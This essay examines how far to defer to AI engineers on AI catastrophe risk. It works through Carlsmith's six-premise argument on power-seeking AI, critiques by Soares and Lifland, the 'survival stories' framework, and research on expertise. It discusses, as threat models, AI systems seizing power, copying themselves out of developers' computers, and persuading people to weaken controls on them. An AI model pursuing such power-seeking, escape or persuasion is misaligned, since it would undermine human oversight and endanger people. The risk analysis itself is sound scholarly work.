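# Splitting AI risk questions to find where engineering knowledge applies

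## What it means to defer on part of a question

To defer to someone is to adopt their opinion because they are better placed to judge. Partial deference means doing this for some parts of a question and leaving the rest to other people or to one's own judgment. A patient does it when she accepts a surgeon's estimate of the risk of a knee operation but decides for herself whether a better knee is worth that risk. The question of whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe can be divided in a similar way. The people who know the technology best build it for a living, but a catastrophe would also depend on economies, governments and armies, which few of them have studied.

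In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is out. He had worked on pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

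Other people with similar careers disagreed. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there told the BBC that the fear seemed exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths. Some of the BBC's contacts answered only "Lol", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian summary of the BBC's report.

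Suppose one engineer who trains large models puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%, and another with the same experience puts it at 2%. A listener who has never trained a model cannot settle their disagreement, but has to decide what to take from each.

### Adopting an expert's probability

The usual example of deference is a weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, then a person who defers to her on the weather, and learns this, also gives rain 60%. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes the idea as a constraint on the listener's probabilities, which in its simplest form is:

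P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

H stands for any claim in the expert's subject, and the vertical bar means "given that". The condition is demanding because it requires the listener to replace their own probability, whatever it was, with the expert's.

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, connects the formula to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when the things she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and her number is then as good a guide as known odds. Few experts are calibrated, but Roussos defends deferring to them anyway because the listener does not know in which direction they err and should still expect to do better with their number than with her own. He adds that matching frequencies is no help with an event that can occur only once. Human extinction is about the clearest case possible, so matching frequencies cannot justify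 trusting an engineer's 50% for extinction as it can a forecaster's 50% for rain.

Elga distinguishes an expert's information from the expert's judgment in forming opinions from it, and a listener who defers relies on both. A drunk forecaster can have the information but be unable to use it, while a sober one can lack a relevant fact. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that a forecaster who doesn't know this gives a 5% chance of rain. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. Similarly, if a listener knows that a government could shut down a data centre in, say, a week, and an engineer doesn't, she can ask for the engineer's probability on that supposition.

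Even so, Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster announced a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. *Deference done better* argues that the formula also becomes inconsistent when the expert is less than certain that she deserves deference. The paper instead treats deferring as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. A listener can check this against particular decisions. She would probably rather use the engineer's opinions than her own to choose her office's software, but she might hesitate to use them to vote on an arms treaty.

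### Three policies for the listener

A listener cannot defer completely to two engineers who disagree, because her probability would have to be both 50% and 2%. Roussos points out that if she defers to them in turn, she ends up with the last speaker's probability. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) presents a formal model of belief change with several sources, which has the same consequence for plain assertions. In that model, two doctors who give opposite reports on X cannot both be experts on X. The model can break the tie when a source of known reliability contradicts one of the doctors in another case, but no such source exists for the end of the world.

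Splitting the difference at 26% may be sensible, but it is not deference to either engineer. The blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* discusses the proof, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, and its core fits this example. Suppose each engineer will name either 2% or 50%, and the listener plans to take the midpoint. She hears 2% from one of them. If the other also names 2%, she ends at 2%, and if the other names 50%, she ends at 26%. Unless she is sure that the two agree, her probability given only the first report is a weighted average of 2% and 26%, which is more than 2%. She was therefore not deferring to the engineer who said 2%.

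Full deference has another problem, which would remain even if there were only one engineer. An engineer's 50% estimate depends partly on opinions about how governments react, how pandemics spread and how wars end, and the listener adopts those along with the engineer's opinions about training models.

A listener who defers on nothing avoids these troubles but loses useful testimony. Elga would not ignore even the drunk forecaster. In the Coxon affair, the listener would lose the point on which the alarmed insiders and their critics seem closest, which is the risk from current models. Coxon told CNN that these models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger also said that they are not an extinction threat. When people who expect disaster say that today's systems cannot cause it, their testimony on that narrower question is useful.

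In 2017, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, was already following the third policy, deferring on parts. She had asked machine-learning researchers what people worried about AI get wrong, and 74 explained. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, sorted their complaints by subject. Some concerned unemployment or machines ruling over people. Social scientists had not settled those matters, so she was not too worried about disagreeing with AI researchers about them. Other complaints concerned the state of the art and how hard it would be to extend. On those, she thought it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and the researchers were wrong. She tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought.

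Grace's sorting was reasonable, but the technical half may have misled her. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that by September 2026 executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were proclaiming an "AGI era", though she adds that the term is poorly defined and heavily debated. The researchers of 2017 knew what their systems could do, but their view of how far those systems were from general AI was a forecast, and Grace accepted both together.

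Partial deference also requires questions that can be judged separately. Elga contrasts a multiplication problem, where a friend's record in arithmetic shows how far to trust her, with a dispute about abortion, where each side judges the other's reliability by her views on souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Much of the argument about AI resembles the abortion dispute. A listener who already thinks the danger is overblown will think an alarmed engineer is wrong on related questions too, and will therefore trust him less on the technical one.

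### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A listener who collects partial answers still has to put them back together, and for that she needs conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the probability that B happens in the cases where A happens. The chain rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a storm on the day of an outdoor concert, and the organiser cancels half the time when there is a storm. Out of 100 such days, 40 would bring a storm and she would cancel on 20 of those 40, so the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The forecaster doesn't know how often the organiser cancels, and the organiser can't forecast storms, but the multiplication is still valid because the two numbers can come from different people.

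It matters which question each person answers. The organiser has to estimate how likely she is to cancel if the storm comes. Suppose she also cancels on 5% of the Saturdays without a storm, because a singer falls ill. Her overall rate of cancelling is then 20% + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. If someone asks her only how likely she is to cancel and multiplies her answer of 23% by the forecaster's 40%, they get about 9%, which is meaningless because it counts the weather twice.

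Roussos works through a similar medical case. Eva has a family history of ovarian cancer and puts her lifetime risk at 4%. She has learned that one person in a thousand carries a certain mutation, and a doctor tells her that carriers have a risk of around 23%. She should defer to the doctor on that conditional risk but leave her probability of carrying the mutation at 0.1%, since the doctor has told her nothing about it. Her overall risk becomes 0.23 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.999, which is still almost exactly 4%. If she then tests positive for the mutation, her risk rises to about 23%.

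The two engineers look different under the same treatment. Let A be the claim that within ten years AI systems outperform people at nearly all work, and B the claim that such systems cause a catastrophe. Assume for simplicity that the catastrophe in question can only come about through A. The engineers' totals might then break down like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
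|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed engineer | 80% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Unconvinced engineer | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |

The engineers agree on A, the question closest to their work, so the listener can adopt their 80% without choosing between them. They disagree only about the question in the second column, where their experience of training models may count for less. If she finds someone better placed to answer that question, and that person says 10%, her total is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If the engineers had disagreed about A instead, she would face the original problem again on a smaller question. Two factors are also very few for a claim this large; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, uses six premises.

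### Builders, domain experts and superforecasters

Here, a builder is someone whose job is to design, train or test frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day. Coxon was one until he resigned. The press often uses a broader definition. Ghaffary cites Elon Musk's estimate that the chance of AI destroying humanity could be as high as 20%, and the 25% chance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives to things going "really, really badly". Both men run companies, and their figures concern different outcomes, since things can go really badly without humanity being destroyed. Fraser is a data scientist at Meta, but that title does not show whether he works on frontier models. Examples can assume two engineers of exactly equal standing, but such pairs are harder to find in practice.

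A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of a question, such as a labour economist on employment or a virologist on epidemics, whether or not they have a forecasting record. Builders are domain experts of a kind, in a field that hardly existed fifteen years ago and where companies work largely in private. They see the results of training runs before the public does, and they find out within weeks or months whether a technical hunch was right. A superforecaster is a generalist who has a measured record of assigning accurate probabilities on short-range questions and does not need inside knowledge of the subject. The name comes from the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run in the 2010s.

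Builders also have a stake in the answer. Their employers gain when the public thinks the product is powerful, and Ghaffary notes that people have often dismissed tech leaders' dire predictions as marketing. People who think AI is a dull tool, or too dangerous to work on, are also less likely to become builders.

### What builders are supposed to know

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sees less reason to credit them with "broad expertise about how the world works beyond their technical expertise", and he singles out their ignorance of war. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes the stronger claim that most of the alarmed insiders know very little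 about the fields from which they imagine extinction will come. Its writer credits the point to Marcus and admits to lacking his particular knowledge. Both pieces are commentary, and neither tests the claim. The same criticism would apply to the unconvinced insiders, who need to know just as much about war and epidemics to be confident that no catastrophe will happen.

In its strongest form, the claim is that builders have expert knowledge of near-term technical matters but know no more than any well-read person about economic, strategic or philosophical ones. This looks too strong. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". That is a claim about strategy, and he had better evidence for it than most outside students of strategy could get. Elga similarly concedes that limiting the forecaster's expertise to the weather is at most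 a rough approximation, because any sort of evidence might bear on a claim about the weather.

Two parts of the technical half of the claim can be checked against evidence. The first is whether scaling, the improvement of AI systems through more computing power, data and training, will continue. Builders and others have made forecasts about this that can be compared with what happened. The second is how training shapes the goals a system ends up with, where experiments can show how well builders understand what they make. The other half requires comparing builders with economists, strategists and philosophers, using a test of expertise that does not simply reward a job title. Economists have at least made predictions that came true or failed, but it is hard to say what would count as a good record on the philosophical questions.

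## Splitting a claim of catastrophe into subquestions

A listener who wants to defer on part of a question first has to decompose it, which means replacing it with several questions whose answers together settle the original. Joe Carlsmith did this for one kind of AI catastrophe, and several later writers have reused or disputed his steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems permanently take power from humanity without anyone intending it. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His estimate excludes other dangers, such as a government using obedient AI systems to seize power.

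His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what having power over people would allow them to do. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each of his six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true:

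| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
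| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. On the second, he expects strong incentives because planning and an understanding of the world would help with many tasks, but he leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised tools handle those tasks instead. He is torn on the third, because developers select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, but strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot. In his fourth estimate, he allows for smaller failures that alert people in time. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six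 Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the sixth.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and high-end probabilities for all six premises raised the total to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell whether he had changed his mind about the technology or about how people would respond to it.

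### What makes a split usable

A listener needs to be able to take each subquestion to a different person and then combine the answers. This works only if the split sets a date, uses checkable definitions, and includes only steps that the catastrophe requires. Each question must also assume that the earlier claims are true.

Many arguments about AI include no date for the events they predict. The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with the claim that humans will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own and ends with AI systems controlling most of the future. Two engineers could both call the first claim likely while one is thinking of 2030 and the other of 2100, or appear to disagree only because they assumed different years. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date for his claims, partly because he and many of his readers should expect to live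 to see whether the claims come true.

Definitions are harder to get right. Someone in 2070 could add up the damage from AI failures and see whether it had passed $1 trillion, but they would struggle to decide whether incentives had been "strong" or one kind of system "much harder" to build than another. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about one of them may have different things in mind. Such misunderstandings are more likely with a word like AGI. Someone who once asked an AI builder for the chance of "AGI by 2026" would now find executives who say it has arrived and critics who say it hasn't. Too much precision can also make a question too narrow. If the fourth premise counted only money stolen from banks, it would be easy to check but would miss an AI system that shut down a power grid.

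People break the rule about conditions without noticing. Suppose a listener takes the fifth question to a political scientist, but asks only how likely it is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. If the political scientist shares all of Carlsmith's views, she will say about 5%, because she has already allowed for the chance that nobody builds such systems. The listener multiplies this by the 13.5% for the first four steps and gets 0.7%, when the right answer is 5.4%. Smaller changes in the conditions matter too. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of his argument that omits the premise about incentives. There he lowers his probability for the third premise from 40% to 35%, because he thinks that without strong incentives, fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to use.

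Finally, someone might add a seventh step, that an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers, and give it 30%. Carlsmith's total would drop to 1.5%. But a system could gain a great deal of power while running exactly where its developer put it, so the escape is optional and the lower number is a mistake. Carlsmith's second premise has a milder form of the same problem. He points out that people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, and for this reason he describes his total as a lower bound. The remedy is to count both cases. If A is the optional step and C the catastrophe, then:

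P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

Carlsmith's last four answers multiply to 9.9%, which is his chance of catastrophe given that APS systems are feasible and the incentives are strong. Suppose the chance would be 2% without strong incentives. Then the risk given feasible systems is 0.8 × 9.9% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.3%, and multiplying by 65% gives 5.4% instead of his 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which AI systems seek power without strictly fitting all six premises.

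### Chains and alternative routes

Carlsmith's split is conjunctive, so every step must happen for the outcome to occur. In a disjunctive split, any one of several routes is enough. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster is at most as likely as the least likely step in a conjunctive split, and at least as likely as the most likely route in a disjunctive one. Real disasters usually combine the two forms.

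Suppose a listener considers three routes to catastrophe by 2070: AI systems seize power (5%), a small group uses obedient AI systems to seize power (4%), and a race to build AI leads to nuclear war (3%). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 11.5%

If the same circumstances tend to bring about all three, they will overlap more and the total will be lower, though never below 5%. Carlsmith's whole chain is only one of these routes, so his 5% is an estimate for that route and not for the total risk from AI.

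A single step can also contain several routes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that expects advanced AI to end in disaster. According to MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), AI that can do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and any one of these would be enough to quickly outperform people. An engineer who doubts that AI will be much faster than people has therefore not given a reason to reject the step.

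Separating the routes also shows trade-offs that a single number for "AI catastrophe" leaves out. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that a remedy for one route can make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from dangerous users, but it also concentrates power.

### Whether a chain makes disaster look unlikely

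Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that Carlsmith's 5% is far too low. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he answers the three questions from Carlsmith's shorter version:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
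| The unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Soares says that most of this gap is a disagreement about AI. Most of the chance of survival in his estimate comes from the possibility that people have more time than he expects, and he told Carlsmith that his odds of survival would be much better if AGI arrived after 2070. But he also objects to the form of the argument. Few people like to give very high probabilities, so a long chain of steps to disaster tends to end in a low number. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. The conditions in Soares (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, include a strategy for using AGI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that work well enough to handle AGI safely.

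The way a claim of catastrophe is split can greatly change a reader's estimate, even when her knowledge of AI stays the same. Suppose she says 50% whenever she is unsure. If she considers three steps that must all happen for disaster, her estimate of the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If she instead considers three conditions that must all hold for survival, her estimate of the chance of survival is 12.5%, which makes the chance of disaster 87.5%.

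Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, has a similar complaint. He compares the problem to a board game, where good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. He thinks people should likewise ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, instead of asking only how it might fail. Carlsmith's steps also encourage readers to think about one dangerous system, but the world would have to avoid disaster with every system anyone builds. If ten developers each ran an independent 10% risk of failure, the chance that at least one would fail is about 65%.

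Carlsmith accepts that the final probability can be sensitive to the number of steps, but replies that a direct forecast, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things must go wrong. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judged this as a single story, without multiplying, would be making a mistake. He thinks some claims really are conjunctive, and that a good split shows how conjunctive they are without adding unnecessary steps. Even the simplest claim of AI catastrophe has at least two stages, because advanced AI has to arrive and then it has to go badly.

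He also doubts that survival requires everything on Soares's list. A research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy version of the alignment problem. Soares's conditions may break the rule against optional steps, this time in a way that raises the estimated risk. He objected to Lifland that a broad search for good outcomes would bring in wars, misuse and other matters outside his report, though he agreed the report could have said more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity.

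In the same appendix, Carlsmith rewrote his premises as claims that things will go well, and arrived at about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is consistent with his 5%, but it is weak evidence against a framing effect, because he already knew which numbers he had to match and says he had got used to the six premises. Lifland's answers are more informative. He used the same six premises and also gave the first one 65%, but his total was 30%, six times Carlsmith's, so much of their disagreement must be about AI. Neither Soares nor Lifland tested whether ordinary readers give lower totals when they see the chain, though an experiment could settle this quite easily.

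A listener can follow Soares's suggestion and split both disaster and survival into steps. Suppose her steps give a 5% probability of disaster and a 20% probability of survival. The two should add up to 100%, so 75% is missing. She has left out some routes, required an unnecessary step, or given a probability that she would change on reflection.

### Splitting by the ways humanity could survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Then they list the ways in which one of the premises might turn out to be false:

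- Plateau: technical barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Ban: humanity stops the research.
- Alignment: the systems become extremely powerful but have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes this as a reversal of the usual debate. She notes that most people start by assuming that humanity survives and then ask what might go wrong, whereas this approach starts by assuming destruction.

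The probabilities still multiply, because humanity is destroyed only if all the stories fail. If a reader gives each story a 30% chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Her list also treats any one story as enough to prevent destruction, which is the form that Soares objects to. A hesitant reader who gives each story a modest chance could end up with a fairly low risk, even though alignment alone may require several things to go right.

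Leonard Dung, another philosopher, raised the problem of missing stories. Many powerful AI systems might exist at once, and the safe ones might restrain the dangerous ones. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story. If the reader gives it 30% as well, her estimate of the risk falls from 24% to 17%. Dung concludes that their method produces an upper bound on the risk. They agree in principle but think the overestimate is small in practice. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but he is unlikely to stay away for a reason nobody thought of.

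The comparison assumes what is in dispute. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen humanity survive extremely powerful AI.

Dung suggests combining this upper bound with methods that give a lower bound, as Carlsmith's does. That would be useful, but both estimates must concern the same event. Carlsmith asks about humanity losing power by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider its destruction over thousands of years. A builder might have a good idea of whether progress will stall in the next few years, but her experience is very little help in predicting a plateau that lasts for millennia.

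### How finely to split

Soares prefers few steps, since someone who answers 50% to everything gets a total of 12.5% with three steps and about 1.5% with six. This tendency to drive totals down by adding stages is known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith found that six premises matched the "chunks" his own uncertainty came in, and he thought an even longer version might be valuable. Others have divided the same argument differently. The appendix of *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a related set of claims, including one for which he has no separate premise, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

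The amount of detail respondents can handle also limits the number of subquestions. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers about the risk that AI systems talk people into weakening the controls on them, using five imagined scenarios. Their first survey design asked for an estimate of every variable in their breakdown of the risk, which participants found slow and too detailed to reason about well. The second asked for a single overall judgment of each scenario, with a list of factors to consider. This was too much to think about at once, and the team could not tell which factors had driven the answers. The third asked four questions about each scenario: how realistic it was, how much persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision, how often such decisions arise, and how much harm would follow. Participants also ranked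 the five scenarios. No participant complained that these questions were too detailed or too coarse.

This is a small study, and a lack of complaints does not show that the answers were accurate. Levy and colleagues think the right level of detail is unsettled and probably depends on the subject. However, participants were less confident about the overall ranking than about the separate questions, which gives some support for splitting. Even with a moderate number of questions, participants made different assumptions about the same question. Some gave low ratings because they expected safeguards to stop the attack, while others assumed the safeguards had already failed and rated what would happen next. The researchers recommend stating such assumptions in the question.

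A listener can often decide where to split a claim by looking for cruxes, the subquestions whose answers would change her view of the main one. In Carlsmith's chain, certainty about the sixth premise would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, so dividing it further would achieve little for someone who shares his estimates. Raising the third from 40% to 80% would double the total. That premise also contains two uncertainties, which Carlsmith discusses separately. The first is how hard it is to build a system that won't seek power in the conditions it will meet. The second is whether unsafe systems would still look attractive to use, which depends partly on regulation, liability and fear of a public backlash. An engineer could answer the first much better than a lawyer could, and the reverse is true of the second, so a listener who treats them as one question is left unsure whom to ask.

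## Deciding whose knowledge bears on each subquestion

Once a listener has a list of subquestions, she has to decide whose answers to adopt. Job titles are only a rough guide. An engineer who trains models might predict next year's systems well but be no better than a layperson at predicting whether a government will restrict them. The listener needs to know which opinions rest on something the engineer has had a chance to learn.

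### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but reached a shared answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). People become skilled at a judgment only if the situation contains reliable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, so a commander who has attended many fires can learn them. A stock trader may have just as much practice, but if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, its price would already have risen.

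Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a system until it passes a safety test and then taking the pass as evidence that the system is safe.

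The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argues that competence depends partly on whether the task is suitable. He thinks researchers had disagreed about experts because some studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while others studied people in static subjects, such as physics. AI builders are somewhere in between. They work with mathematics and machines, but the machines change quickly, and a pattern an engineer learned on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

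Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, the professions whose experts perform well and those whose experts perform poorly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. It also makes people overconfident. Financial and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, and they carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. An engineer who is often right about training runs could easily feel just as sure about predictions for 2070.

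### Four questions about a group

A listener can turn these findings into a test. For each subquestion, she asks about each group that might answer it:

- Do its members get repeated, prompt feedback on questions like this one?
- Do they have evidence that others lack?
- Do they have a record of right and wrong answers that someone has counted?
- Would their interests bend the answer?

Builders get good feedback on whether a change in training will improve a model, but nobody has had feedback on whether AI systems will disempower humanity. Questions such as whether companies will keep using a system after it causes an accident fall in between, because other industries provide cases to learn from.

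The listener shouldn't substitute the engineer's confidence for this test, because Kahneman and Klein found that how sure people feel is a poor sign of whether their intuition is valid. They did notice that engineers and weather forecasters usually resist giving opinions outside their field, which they link to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. An engineer forecasting 2070 has none of these. The listener needs the test mainly when she has to take someone's word. If the engineer can show her an experiment, she can ask other people to check it.

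Interests can bias answers in different directions on different subquestions. An AI company gains when the public thinks its systems are powerful, and also when the public thinks they are safe. An engineer who shares her employer's interests might therefore overestimate the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build APS systems, and underestimate that of his third, that safe ones are much harder to build. Someone whose salary depends on concern about AI risk has a reason to overestimate both. An answer that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, as when an engineer at an AI company says that nobody knows how to make powerful systems safe.

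### More evidence or better reasoning

A builder's clearest advantage is evidence. She may have used models that her company has not released, and she knows about failed experiments that nobody published. This makes her what the philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls a database-expert, someone we defer to because she has more information than we do. Hall distinguishes a database-expert from an analyst-expert, someone we defer to because she is better at judging what a given body of information supports.

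The two call for different kinds of deference. If a database-expert knows everything the listener knows and more, the listener can simply adopt her probability. An analyst-expert may know less than the listener does, so the listener should adopt the probability that the expert would give on the listener's evidence:

P(H | E, and the expert's probability for H given E is x) = x

Here H is the claim in question and E is everything the listener knows that bears on it. Elga's forecaster is an analyst-expert for a listener who has secretly seeded the clouds, because the listener knows something she doesn't.

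To tell which kind of expert an engineer is, the listener can imagine giving a careful outsider a month with everything the engineer has seen. If the outsider's estimates would then be just as good, the engineer's advantage was information. This might be true of estimates of how well next year's models will do on a programming test. The engineer would probably still be better at explaining why a model behaves strangely during training, because she has practice in interpreting such results. In reality, she often can't share what she has seen, so the listener has to rely on her conclusion.

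An engineer's information advantage shrinks once her company releases the model and outsiders can test it. It doesn't extend to what other companies keep private, and it doesn't make her opinions on other subjects more reliable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise, which comes from experience and training, from intelligence, which is pure reasoning ability. A very intelligent engineer who has read a few books on war may reason about it well, but no better than an equally intelligent person who has read the same books.

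### The record on AI timelines

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are a hard case for this test, because builders have relevant evidence but no feedback on the event itself. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They argued on theoretical grounds that experts were unlikely to do well at this task, and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts', which seemed to confirm the argument.

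That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column separating experts from other people. They had apparently used a column showing how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

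| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong warns that the data are extremely sparse. The difference removes the evidence that experts have no special knowledge, but it doesn't show that they know more. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to become AGI researchers, so researchers' predictions could differ from the public's without being more accurate. We can only judge the experts' track record from predictions whose dates have passed.

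Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used case studies to illustrate that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe supporting evidence from a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgments with simple statistical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies and the people in 8, with no difference in the other 65. They think rules do better when cues are weak because a rule uses the same cues in the same way each time. A trend line may therefore be more useful than an engineer's intuition on a question such as how fast AI will improve, even if engineers supplied the data.

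### Earlier attempts to sort the questions

Armstrong and Sotala also recommended breaking arguments into parts to see whose expertise applies. Their example is the philosopher John Lucas's claim that AI is impossible because a formal system of a certain complexity can't recognise the truth of one of its own statements, whereas people can. They found that the claim rests on a hidden assumption that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an ideal logician than like a person. Logicians can explain the result about formal systems, but people who work with programs are better placed to judge that assumption.

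Englander's *Does the following seem like a reasonable brief summary* lists the main disagreements about AI risk among people familiar with the arguments and stars those that are at least partly about social science or economics. The list includes how hard the technical problem is, whether people will see the danger and react in time, whether developers will need some way to prevent a race, and how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe. A listener who only wants a probability can leave out the last one, because it concerns what to do with the answer.

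Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, collected 30 questions that would help with technical safety work but probably need expertise from outside AI. *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* divides them into six on understanding the safety problem, eleven on solving it, seven on forecasting and six on the field itself. Several are close to Carlsmith's premises. Ngo's question about how strong the economic and technological pressures are to build very general systems instead of narrow ones is almost the second premise. His question about the economics of chips and data centres bears on the first, and his question about what variation in human motivation shows about the link between goals and intelligence bears on the third. Ngo's version of that last question needs people who study the brain, though an engineer might have assumed it belonged to her field.

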